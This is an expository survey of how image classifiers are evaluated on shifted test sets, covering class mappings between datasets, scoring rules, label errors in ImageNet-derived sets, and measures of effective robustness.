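Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo (2014), in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*, aligned the classes of twelve image collections. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, later matched ImageNet's 1,000 classes to those of DomainNet, which has 345 classes of pictures in six styles, from photographs to quick line drawings. A class in the test dataset can relate to the model's classes in five ways:

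| Relation | In the test dataset | In the model's list | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | "Banana" | "Banana" | Compare answer and label directly |
| One-to-many | "Bird" | Dozens of kinds of bird | Accept any of them |
| Many-to-one | "Tennis shoes" and "sneakers" | One class for both | Merge the two test classes |
| Partly overlapping | "Bird", including gulls | Many birds, but no gull | Remove the gulls, or accept some unfair errors |
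| Absent | "Coin" | Nothing | Leave the class out |

Partial overlap between classes is easy to miss because their names can fit well. An ImageNet classifier shown a gull might predict "albatross", which the mapping accepts as a bird, or it might label something else in the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained networks to recognise broad classes, leaving some subtypes of each class out of the training data. The networks misclassified 13.2% of images of subtypes they had trained on and 59.7% of images of the others. A classifier could therefore do badly on another dataset's birds simply because ImageNet lacks their species.

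### Matching names and correcting the result

Rusak and colleagues started with the quickest way to build a mapping, which is to compare the names of the classes. The comparison matched DomainNet's "hot dog" with "dog". It also failed to put the orangutan under "monkey", because none of ImageNet's names for the animal contains that word. They corrected such cases by hand. Strictly speaking, an orangutan is an ape, so this correction depends on a judgement about how DomainNet's labellers used the word "monkey".

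They then checked a classifier's answers on DomainNet's photographs to see whether they had missed any ImageNet classes. This is a good way to find missing classes, but adding every class that the classifier often predicted would count its mistakes as correct answers.

The final mapping connects 164 DomainNet classes to 463 ImageNet classes. Of the DomainNet classes, 102 have exactly one counterpart and 32 have two, while "monkey" and "snake" each cover 28 ImageNet classes, "bird" covers 39 and "dog" covers 132. Rusak and colleagues describe all 132 as breeds. ImageNet has only 120 dog breeds, so the group must also contain other classes, perhaps wild relatives such as the dingo.

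Name matching also fails when a word has two meanings. In the 2014 testbed, "bat" usually meant the animal, but in SUN, a collection of scenes, it meant a baseball or badminton bat. "Saddle" meant a horse's saddle in one dataset and a bicycle's in another. Matching WordNet entries instead of words avoids this problem if both datasets use WordNet. WordNet's hierarchy can also supply the whole mapping, as in the video test sets of *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), whose classes are all ancestors of ImageNet classes.

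Even when an entry is correct, the images may not fit it. At the time of the testbed, ImageNet had no class "coin". The nearest one was "planchet", a blank disc that a mint has not yet stamped, and many of the pictures in that class showed ordinary coins. The datasets also had different rules for what counted as a picture of an object. An image from SUN counted as a "mug" if a mug appeared anywhere in the list of visible objects, while images in Caltech-101 showed a centred object and little else.

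Aligning the four largest collections left 114 common classes, only 40 of which had more than 20 images in each collection. Tommasi and colleagues also made a looser set of 105 classes, each shared by at least four collections. To get that many, they merged narrow classes into broad ones, so that "boat" covered kayaks, canoes, schooners and ferries. Classes shared by several datasets tend to be common objects with familiar names, and a classifier's accuracy on them may not be typical of its accuracy on other classes.

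### Scoring by similarity of meaning

Sarvadevabhatla, Venkatraman and Babu (2016), in *'Part'ly first among equals*, avoided a manual mapping by giving partial credit. They tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures from PASCAL and scored each answer by its closeness to the correct label in WordNet, using a standard formula called Wu-Palmer similarity. If $d(a)$ is the depth of an entry in the hierarchy and $c$ is the most specific entry that lies above both $a$ and $b$ (or is one of them), then

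$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{2\,d(c)}{d(a)+d(b)}$$

The score is 1 for an exact match. Partial credit removes the need to decide which answers count as correct, but distance in the hierarchy is a poor guide to correctness. In WordNet, "dog" and "wolf" are both directly below "canine", while "whippet" is four levels below "dog". If "canine" has depth 13, the similarity to "dog" is 26/28, or 0.93, for "wolf" and 28/32, or 0.88, for "whippet". For a picture of a whippet labeled "dog", the classifier would get more credit for answering "wolf" than "whippet".

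Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues also used a manual mapping for a preliminary test, in which the median error rate was 24% for GoogLeNet and 35% for AlexNet. Error rates are easier to interpret than an average similarity because each answer is either right or wrong.

### Restricting answers and combining scores

Even with a mapping in place, the tester has to turn the model's 1,000 scores into one answer from the test dataset's list. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its own class $j$, and let $G_k$ be the group of model classes that the mapping assigns to test class $k$. There are three simple ways to give the whole group a score:

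$$s_k^{\max}=\max_{j\in G_k}p_j,\qquad s_k^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j\in G_k}p_j,\qquad s_k^{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{j\in G_k}p_j$$

Taking the maximum uses only the strongest class in each group. If the model may predict any of its 1,000 classes, this is the same as accepting its top prediction whenever that class belongs to the right group. Rusak and colleagues scored DomainNet this way. Taori and colleagues had also taken the maximum, but their procedure formed the groups automatically from the ImageNet hierarchy. Rusak and colleagues rejected it because they expected a manual check to give cleaner groups.

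A dog can belong to only one of the listed breeds, so the probability that a picture shows a dog is the sum of the breeds' probabilities. But the sum is reliable only if those probabilities are accurate, and errors add up in large groups. If a model gives each of 132 dog classes a meaningless 0.2%, the total probability for "dog" is 26%.

The mean has the opposite problem of favoring classes with few counterparts. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to "whippet", the mean over the 132 classes in the "dog" group is still less than 1%, so a class with only one counterpart can easily score higher.

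The tester also has to decide which answers to allow. One option is to restrict the model to the classes that both datasets share, and ignore its scores for everything else. An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that a classifier has five classes (whippet, beagle, pug, tabby and quilt) and the test dataset has only two, dog and cat. The classifier gives these probabilities for five pictures:

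| Picture | Label | Whippet | Beagle | Pug | Tabby | Quilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 60% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | Dog | 20% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | Dog | 25% | 3% | 2% | 15% | 55% |
| 4 | Cat | 20% | 15% | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| 5 | Cat | 5% | 5% | 0% | 30% | 60% |

The same numbers produce accuracies from 40% to 100%:

| Rule | Correct pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
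| Allow all five answers and count any breed as "dog" | 1, 4 | 40% |
| As above, but leave out pictures whose top answer is "quilt" | 1, 4 | 100% (two pictures left) |
| Allow only dog and cat, using the maximum | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 80% |
| Allow only dog and cat, using the sum | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 80% |
| Allow only dog and cat, using the mean | 1, 4, 5 | 60% |

The maximum and the sum give the same accuracy here but get different pictures right. In picture 2, the classifier gives the three breeds 45% in total but gives no single breed as much as "tabby", so only the sum gives the correct answer. In picture 4, the animal is a cat, but the breeds have 50% in total, and the sum gives the wrong answer.

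Whether to restrict the answers depends on the use. If an animal shelter receives only photographs of dogs and cats, it can ignore "quilt", and the restricted accuracy is the relevant one. If the program has to sort photographs of anything, answering "quilt" for a dog is a failure, and restricting the answers hides it. Comparisons with people sometimes require a restriction too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* limited its models to ten classes in one experiment because its human participants chose from those ten.

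### Cutting the reference test set to the same classes

Measuring a drop in accuracy requires a reference score for the same task. ImageNet's usual score is a poor reference for DomainNet because labeling a whippet "beagle" is an error on ImageNet, while both breeds count as correct answers for DomainNet's "dog" class. Rusak and colleagues report enough ResNet-50 results to compare three versions of the test on DomainNet's photographs, the style closest to ImageNet.

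| Version of the test | Error on ImageNet | Error on DomainNet photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with all 1,000 classes | 23.9% | 40.1% | 16.2 points |
| ImageNet with only the mapped classes, merged as in DomainNet | 12.1% | 40.1% | 28.0 points |
| Both without images whose predicted class has no counterpart | 13.4% | 17.2% | 3.8 points |

The second version is the fairest. It shows a much larger loss than the first because merging the classes and leaving out the unmatched ones halves the error on ImageNet.

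The third version nearly eliminates the loss, but mainly by removing errors. An answer with no counterpart in DomainNet is always wrong, so leaving out images that received such answers removes only mistakes. It left out 27.6% of DomainNet's photographs. Rusak and colleagues include this version as an extra analysis and use the 40.1% in their main results. This version does show that most of the errors on the photographs were answers from outside the shared classes, so restricting the answers to those classes could have changed the result a lot.

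A tester can avoid the mapping by retraining the model on the new dataset's labels. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) did this with frames from YouTube videos, after finding an average accuracy drop of 27% for unchanged ImageNet models. But a retrained model has already learned from images of the new source, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well the original classifier works on them.

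### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a test set meant to break the usual connections between an object and how people photograph it. In ImageNet, for example, a chair usually stands upright in a typical setting. A classifier might rely on such regularities without anyone noticing, because ImageNet's test images share them.

The team listed 420 household objects and removed those that were rare, hard to move, unsafe or otherwise unsuitable, which left 313. Workers on Mechanical Turk then photographed the objects in their own homes. For each picture, the software chose at random:

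- one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom)
- one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees)
- one of 50 rotations of the object

An animated box on each worker's phone showed how to turn the object. The workers saw no example photographs, because these might have led them to choose similar-looking objects.

The team received 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of screens, which workers took when they did not have the object. Others came from workplaces where many workers used the same backgrounds. Reviewers removed only pictures that clearly broke the rules, so that the set would still include objects that are hard to recognise. The licence forbids training on the images, and each image has a one-pixel red border that helps people find copies in other datasets.

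Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes are also in ImageNet. They account for 18,574 images, so almost two-thirds of the test set cannot be used to test an ImageNet classifier. On the shared classes, six networks from AlexNet to PNASNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues calculated ImageNet accuracy for the 113 classes alone and found them only slightly harder than the average class, so the choice of classes does not explain the drop.

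### Borji's reanalysis

In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) argued that part of the drop came from the evaluation procedure. ImageNet pictures usually show one object up close, while ObjectNet pictures often include other household items. A classifier that names one of those items gets no credit, even if the item is in the picture.

In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes. With his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole images, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. The original code was not available, and his accuracies on whole images were lower than those Barbu and colleagues had published. Accuracy on the boxes was therefore only about 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures. Borji suggests that the original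 team may have combined a network's answers for several altered copies of each image, which he did not do.

Using the boxes therefore recovers 10 to 15 points of the 40 to 45 point drop, or roughly a quarter to a third, when compared directly with the published results. Using the original code on the boxes might recover more. Borji estimated that even a gain of 30 points would leave a gap of at least 15, and concluded that ObjectNet was still a hard test.

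Barbu and colleagues describe the objects in ObjectNet as mostly centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as not very cluttered. Borji thought the backgrounds were more cluttered than ImageNet's, but had not measured this when he first made the argument. The large gains from cropping suggest that the surroundings matter. However, cropping to a box also makes the object larger in the network's input and marks where the object is. A person who already knew the label drew the box, and a classifier in ordinary use gets no such help. Borji also compared results on cropped ObjectNet pictures with published results on uncropped ImageNet ones, and cropping the ImageNet pictures might have raised accuracy on them too.

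Some of the remaining errors come from the labels and class names. Borji found wrong labels, objects that people could hardly recognise, and groups of easily confused classes, such as "bath towel", "full-sized towel" and "dishrag or hand towel". A classifier with one towel class can't separate these, so its score depends on which of them are mapped to that class.

Cropping also improved accuracy on corrupted images. Borji applied 14 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C to 1,130 ObjectNet pictures, and the three networks he tested were more accurate on the cropped boxes than on the whole images at every severity.

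### Models that take their classes from text

For a zero-shot model such as CLIP, the tester writes the class list as short texts, usually something like "a photo of a whippet". To test on DomainNet, the tester can use DomainNet's class names and doesn't have to decide which 132 ImageNet classes count as dogs.

For a zero-shot model, the mapping depends on how the classes are worded. "A photo of a bat" could refer to an animal or to sports equipment. A class name can also be wrong for its images. Almost all the pictures in ImageNet's class "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets, so *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "domestic ferret" instead. With the official name, a zero-shot model could score lower because it can distinguish the two animals. A classifier trained on ImageNet's labels would not have this problem,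 because it learns each class from the images rather than from its name.

Multimodal language models, such as those behind chatbots that accept pictures, make the mapping more complicated because they answer in free text. Kisel and colleagues tested five of them on 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes, using three protocols:

1. In the **open-world** protocol, the model names the object without seeing a list. A text encoder, like the one in CLIP, then finds the ImageNet class name closest in meaning to the answer.
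2. In the **multiple-choice** protocol, the model chooses from four names, one of which is correct.
3. In the **closed-world** protocol, the prompt contains all 1,000 class names and the model has to choose one.

Models sometimes ignore the list in the closed-world protocol. Qwen3-VL, for example, answered "camera lens" for a picture of a lens cap, although ImageNet has no class of that name. Earlier studies counted such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues added a variant that replaces them with the closest name on the list. These are the results by ImageNet's original labels, although the study also relabelled the images:

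| Model | Open-world | Closed-world | Closed-world with closest name | Answers outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 10.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 26.8% |

The fifth model, PaliGemma 2, could not take a prompt long enough for the full list, and scored 37.1% in the open-world protocol.

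The images and labels are the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from the procedure. They are large enough to change the models' ranking. InternVL3.5 is second in the plain closed-world test and last of these four in the open-world test. LLaVA-OneVision gains 18.6 points when it doesn't have to choose from a list, which suggests that the long list, rather than the images, caused many of its errors.

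Finding the closest name corrects only some of the answers outside the list. GPT-4o gave 5.3% of its answers outside the list, but this step raised its accuracy by only one point, so about a fifth of those answers were matched to the labelled class. The result also depends on the text encoder. The study tried three encoders and used the one with the highest open-world accuracy for each model, which slightly favours the open-world results.

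Multiple-choice tests gave much higher scores. On a sample of 625 images, one per class, GPT-4o's accuracy was:

- 99.6% when the three wrong options were random classes
- 95.9% when they had names similar in meaning to the correct one
- 90.7% when they were classes that EVA-02, a strong ImageNet classifier, tends to confuse with the correct one
- 74.7% when the prompt listed all 999 other classes

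EVA-02 scored 90.1% on the full set of images, choosing from all 1,000 classes. A four-option score can't be compared with a 1,000-class one, so GPT-4o's 99.6% doesn't show that it is the better classifier. In the closed-world test, GPT-4o scored about 15 points lower than EVA-02. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Accuracy also depended on how the models were prompted. When models had to answer with a class number instead of a name, accuracy on the same sample fell from 74.2% to 70.2% for GPT-4o and from 42.6% to 7.7% for LLaVA-OneVision. When Kisel and colleagues sent ten images in one request, GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.0% if all ten belonged to the same class and 75.8% if they were a random mixture, because it often gave every image in a request the same label. A tester who sends a dataset in batches sorted by class could therefore overstate a model's accuracy by about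 ten points.

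## Wrong labels and images with several right answers

A classifier can recognise everything in an image and still be marked wrong if the label is incorrect or names only one of several things in the picture. A class mapping, which defines the answers that match each label, doesn't fix either problem. If such images are more common in a new test set than in the reference test set, measured accuracy drops even for a classifier that recognises the objects in both equally well.

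### Four kinds of faulty label

Some labels name an object that isn't in the picture. Kisel and colleagues found many tigers in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, although "tiger" is a separate class. They also found 797 validation images with an exact copy in the training set labeled as a different class. A network that has learned the training label will get the validation copy wrong. Removing exact duplicates raised the accuracy of one ImageNet-trained network from 85.6% to 86.6%.

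Other images show objects from several of the listed classes, but the label names only one. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "picket fence", with the fence in the background and a groom, a suit and a gown in front. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* asked people to pick the main object in such images, and for nearly a third of them, people most often chose something other than the labelled object. Every model's top-1 accuracy was more than ten points lower on images with several classes.

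Classes can also overlap. ImageNet has both "laptop" and "notebook" computers, and its class "tusker" covers any animal with tusks, including African elephants. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on training images labelled "laptop", it classified 45% as "notebook" and 36% as "laptop". A classifier can only guess between two such classes unless it has learned the labellers' habits.

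Some images show nothing on the list of classes, such as the domestic ferrets labeled "black-footed ferret". Every answer the classifier can give for these images is false, and it gets credit only if its answer matches the false label.

Correcting the labels doesn't remove all errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed the remaining mistakes of a few top models on ImageNet images that already had several accepted labels. The reviewers judged nearly half of these predictions to be correct, but found 40% obviously wrong.

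### Relabelling the validation set

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. People checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged, so the method could miss other wrong labels. Several teams have relabelled larger parts of the set, but they often disagree. Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one study, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of all validation images.

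Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated all 50,000 images from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked through the classes in 97 groups of related ones, so that nobody had to keep 1,000 classes in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its images and wrote down what each class contains, which was sometimes far from the WordNet definition. The annotator then drew a box around each object of a listed class, with suggestions from an object detector and from OpenCLIP.

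At first the team tried to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and whether they got a label depended on how hard the annotator looked. The team therefore decided to label only objects that a person notices immediately. A second pass, using suggestions from multimodal language models, is still under way, and the team expects it to make only small changes.

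The published counts divide the validation set as follows:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One listed class, and the original label names it | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One listed class, but the original label names another | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several listed classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several listed classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
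| No listed class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

About 12% of the original labels are therefore wrong, counting the images that show no listed class. Only 57% of the images show a single object from a listed class and have a label that names it, which is how the task is usually described.

To score models on the new labels, Volkov and colleagues used multi-label accuracy, which accepts any valid label. If $\hat y_i$ is the model's top answer for image $i$ and $Y_i$ is the set of valid labels, then

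$$A_{\text{multi}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i\in Y_i\big]$$

Images that show no listed class were left out. On the rest, the new labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. SigLIP2, a zero-shot model similar to CLIP, rose from 85.8% to 88.4%. But EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%.

EVA-02 gained little from the more generous rule, so it must have lost credit on other images, because repeating a labelling error no longer counts as correct under the new labels. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 had given the wrong original label for at least a third of the 4,150 images that show some listed class but not the labelled one. Networks trained on ImageNet evidently learn some of its labelling errors along with its classes.

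Measured by multi-label accuracy, EVA-02 scored 91.5% on images with one valid label and 92.3% on images with six or more. So the ten-point loss that earlier researchers measured on images with several objects probably came mostly from accepting only one label per image.

ReImageNet also has errors. The annotators were not wildlife experts, they all had a European background, and the suggestions may have influenced them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReImageNet with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which raters accepted or rejected classes proposed by models. The overall error rates are similar, at 11.1% for ReImageNet by Guo's count and 15.7% for ReaL, but of the 9,858 original labels that at least one of them marks as wrong, both mark only 3,008.

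### How label errors affect the two kinds of test

ImageNet-C has the same share of wrong labels as the ImageNet validation set because corrupted images keep their original labels. Newly collected images get new labels, which can be better or worse than the old ones.

Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels in a test set, and $a$ the classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled images. Let $q$ be the share of wrongly labelled images for which the classifier happens to give the recorded label. Its measured accuracy is

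$$A=(1-e)\,a+e\,q$$

Suppose first that $q$ is zero. The table shows four invented cases, with the share of wrong labels in brackets.

| Test | True accuracy, reference to shifted | Measured on reference set | Measured on shifted set | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild corruption | 90% to 90% | 85.5% (5% wrong) | 85.5% (5% wrong) | none |
| Strong corruption | 90% to 70% | 85.5% (5% wrong) | 66.5% (5% wrong) | −19.0 points |
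| New images, worse labels | 90% to 90% | 85.5% (5% wrong) | 79.2% (12% wrong) | −6.3 points |
| New images, better labels | 90% to 84% | 79.2% (12% wrong) | 79.8% (5% wrong) | +0.6 points |

A corruption test uses the same labels for the clean and corrupted images, so wrong labels make the measured loss of accuracy slightly too small but can't create a loss where there is none. In a test on new images, the new labels may be wrong more or less often than the original ones, and that difference can create an apparent loss of several points or hide a real one.

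Equal error rates don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because $q$ may change. Suppose that 12% of the labels are wrong in both sets and true accuracy is 90% in both. A network that repeats a third of the wrong labels in the reference set, as EVA-02 seems to, scores 83.2% there. If the new set's labellers made different mistakes, which the network never learned to repeat, it scores 79.2%. The four-point drop comes entirely from the wrong labels that the network repeated in the reference set.

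Images with several valid labels can also distort the results of a corruption test. Fog might change a classifier's prediction from "computer mouse" to "computer keyboard" for a photograph of a desk with both. Top-1 accuracy counts this as an error caused by fog, though the new prediction is also correct. Accepting every label that is valid for the clean image avoids this, provided that the fog hasn't hidden one of the objects.

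The reference labels are much cleaner on CIFAR-10. Guo reports that only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common label among about 50 human votes per image. So when a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set has wrong labels, like those that *Deephys* found in CIFAR-10.2, the reference test set has few wrong labels to offset their effect on the accuracy comparison.

### ImageNetV2 with every valid label accepted

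Testing whether images with several valid labels explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 required relabeling the dataset. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) had the model EVA-02 propose 20 classes for each of the 10,000 images, and two annotators selected the ones they saw. A more experienced annotator revised the selection for the 6,425 images where the two disagreed or left out the original label. After this process, 47.9% of the images had more than one label, and 1.3% had none.

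The later study of the single-label assumption, which Anzaku and colleagues first posted in December 2024, used these labels for ImageNetV2 and the ReaL labels for ImageNet. By this count, about 48% of ImageNetV2's images have several valid labels, compared with about 16% of ImageNet's. The study then scored 315 networks on both sets:

| Scoring rule | Drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
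| Only the original label counts | 6 to 14 points |
| Any valid label counts | 0 to 11 points |

When any valid label was accepted, 78 of the 315 networks had a gap of less than one point. Many others still lost several points, so the study overstates its results when it concludes that the networks do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 on average. Elsewhere it acknowledges that a difference remains.

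A more basic problem with the comparison is that ImageNetV2's annotators chose from 20 proposed classes and often had their work revised, while ReaL's raters saw about eight proposals per image. People who consider more classes will usually accept more of them, and a longer list of valid labels makes an image easier to classify correctly. The generous rule was therefore probably more generous on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, which would shrink the gap even if the images were equally crowded.

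Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people review both sets with the same method. The reviewers checked all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 networks had given on 40,683 images and marked each one right or wrong. In a sample of 1,000 images from each set, 30.0% of the ImageNet images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images had several valid labels. This difference is 4.4 points, compared with 32 points in the single-label study.

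All the networks still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2, so accepting every valid answer removes only part of the original drop. But the single-label study tested many newer networks, and some of them may really have a smaller drop. To find out, researchers would need to test those networks using labels that one team had collected for both sets.

The single-label study also reports a stricter score, which checks whether a network's top $k$ answers match all $k$ valid labels and weights all images equally, however many labels they have. The gap on this score is 0 to 6 points. But the formula printed in the study also credits a network for each of the hundreds of absent classes it leaves out, so it could hardly produce a gap of six points. The published scores must come from a different calculation, which makes the smaller gap hard to interpret.

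Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the drop. Guo calculates that 11.9% of ImageNetV2's labels are wrong, according to a relabelling of that dataset. The figure for ImageNet is lower according to ReImageNet and higher according to ReaL, so there is no clear sign that ImageNetV2's labels are worse.

### Errors in other test sets built on ImageNet's classes

No one has relabelled most of the other sets in full, so Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in them indirectly. They looked only at images where GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP2 model, which tend to make different mistakes, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, this shared answer rarely disagreed with the corrected labels. If it disagrees with another test set's labels more often than that, the researchers attribute the excess to wrong labels in that set.

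The two models agreed on 6,801 ImageNetV2 images, and their answer differed from the label for 11.15% of them, compared with 4.74% of the ImageNet images they agreed on. Applying the difference of 6.41 percentage points to the 6,801 images gives an estimate of 436 wrong labels.

| Test set | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet (same classes) | Shared answer contradicts the set's own labels | Estimated wrong labels, as a share of the whole set |
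|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 2.6% | 14.8% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.7% | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 5.3% | 9.0% | 2.3% |

The estimates don't firmly support Volkov and colleagues' conclusions that they are lower bounds and that the derived sets amplify ImageNet's errors. The method assumes that the two models are as reliable on sketches or deliberately difficult photographs as on ordinary ImageNet pictures. If they aren't, some of the excess consists of the models' own mistakes. The two columns also use different rules. ImageNet's corrected labels accept any listed object in the picture, while the other sets usually accept only one, so an answer that names a second object in those sets counts as evidence of a wrong label. The estimates are more useful as a warning that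 several per cent of the labels in these sets may be wrong.

### ImageNet-Hard and the robustness of zero-shot models

Label errors are much more common in test sets built from images that models get wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of 10,980 images from several ImageNet-style datasets, chosen because CLIP misclassified all 324 zoomed crops of each image. An image can be selected this way because it is difficult, or because its label is wrong and any sensible answer is counted as an error.

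Guo measured the effect by screening ImageNet's validation images, for which corrected labels exist. All 66 of the ImageNet-trained networks in the main analysis failed on 1,892 images. Of those with a clear verdict in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels before screening, $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive and $f$ the share of all images that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

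$$\theta=\frac{\pi\,c}{f}$$

Here, about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images remained, compared with less than 4% of all images. Only 11% of the remaining images were correctly labelled pictures of a single listed object that no network identified, which are the images a hard test set should contain.

Guo then corrected ImageNet-Hard. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and Guo matched most of these to their originals in the validation set. For 32% of the matched images with a clear verdict, every answer that ImageNet-Hard accepts was wrong. For matched images that were corrupted copies, Guo used the ReImageNet labels of the clean originals.

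The other half, mostly sketches and ObjectNet photographs, had no such relabelling. For these, Guo used two multimodal language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges. Each judge saw the image, the accepted labels and up to four alternatives suggested by three classifiers. Guo counted an image as mislabelled if both judges rejected its label, which they did for 36% of these images. If both also named the same replacement, Guo added it to the accepted answers.

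These corrections changed the apparent robustness of 22 zero-shot models. Guo measured each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy on ImageNet-Hard minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. The expected accuracy came from a line fitted to the scores of 67 ImageNet-trained networks and refitted after the corrections.

| Images | Source of the corrections | Mean with original answers | Mean with corrected answers |
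|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet-Hard | Both | −3.7 points | +2.1 points |
| Images from ImageNet | People | −12.5 points | −8.4 points |
| Images from other sources | Two model judges | +6.5 points | +14.7 points |

Zero-shot models seem less robust than ImageNet-trained networks of the same ImageNet accuracy when scored with the original answers, but more robust when scored with the corrected ones. Both bootstrap intervals exclude zero (−4.2 to −3.2 before correction and 1.5 to 2.7 after), but they account only for chance in which images were included, not for errors by the judges.

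The change of sign depends on those judges. The mean stayed clearly negative in the half that people had relabelled. With only the human corrections, the mean for the whole set, weighting the two halves by size, is roughly −1.5 points, so these alone would probably not have changed the sign.

To check the judges, Guo had one volunteer label 200 of the non-ImageNet images without seeing the judges' answers. The volunteer reached a decision on 143 images and found 41% of those images' labels wrong. When both judges rejected a label, the volunteer agreed 84% of the time, but the judges missed about a third of the errors the volunteer found. On ImageNet-A, they missed 13 of the 14 errors. One of the three classifiers that suggested alternatives was also a zero-shot model, which could have favoured similar models. Guo checked this by leaving out all three, and the mean still moved from −3.9 to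 +1.9.

The scoring was also lenient. Guo added the corrected classes to the accepted answers but kept the original labels, so a model could still get credit for a wrong label. This scoring raised the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half by 8.0 points. The gain was 1.0 point when only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image counted as correct.

Guo also kept the original labels for the ImageNet scores, which determine the expected accuracy. In ReImageNet, corrected labels raised the accuracy of zero-shot models by two to three points, and that of ImageNet-trained networks by about one point or less. Correcting the labels on both sides of the comparison would therefore raise the accuracy expected of zero-shot models and probably reduce their gain.

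## Separating robustness from accuracy

A model may do better on a shifted test set only because it is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A has an accuracy of 80% on the reference test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B has 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while A's drops only 5. To find out whether a training method improves robustness, researchers need a measure that accounts for the model's accuracy on the reference test set.

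### Four measures for the same two models

The simplest measures are the accuracy on the shifted set and the size of the drop. Taori and colleagues add two more. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the reference test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. The baseline $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model whose reference accuracy is $x$. **Effective robustness** is the model's accuracy above or below that baseline:

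$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

**Relative robustness** compares a model with an earlier version of itself. If a robustness intervention turns model $f$ into model $f'$, then

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose the shifted set is ImageNetV2. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to it, a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should score $1.11\times 80-20.2=68.6\%$ on ImageNetV2, and a model with 90% should score 79.7%. Suppose also that someone made B by applying an intervention to A.

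| Measure | Model A | Model B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the shifted set | 75% | 76% | B |
| Drop from the reference set | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| Effective robustness | +6.4 points | −3.7 points | A |
| Relative robustness | | +1 point | B |

B is the better choice for classifying images like those in the shifted set, because it gets more of them right. But effective robustness is the better measure of whether the intervention did more than raise accuracy in general. By that measure the intervention did harm, since an ordinary model with 90% accuracy on ImageNet would have scored 79.7% on the shifted set, more than B did.

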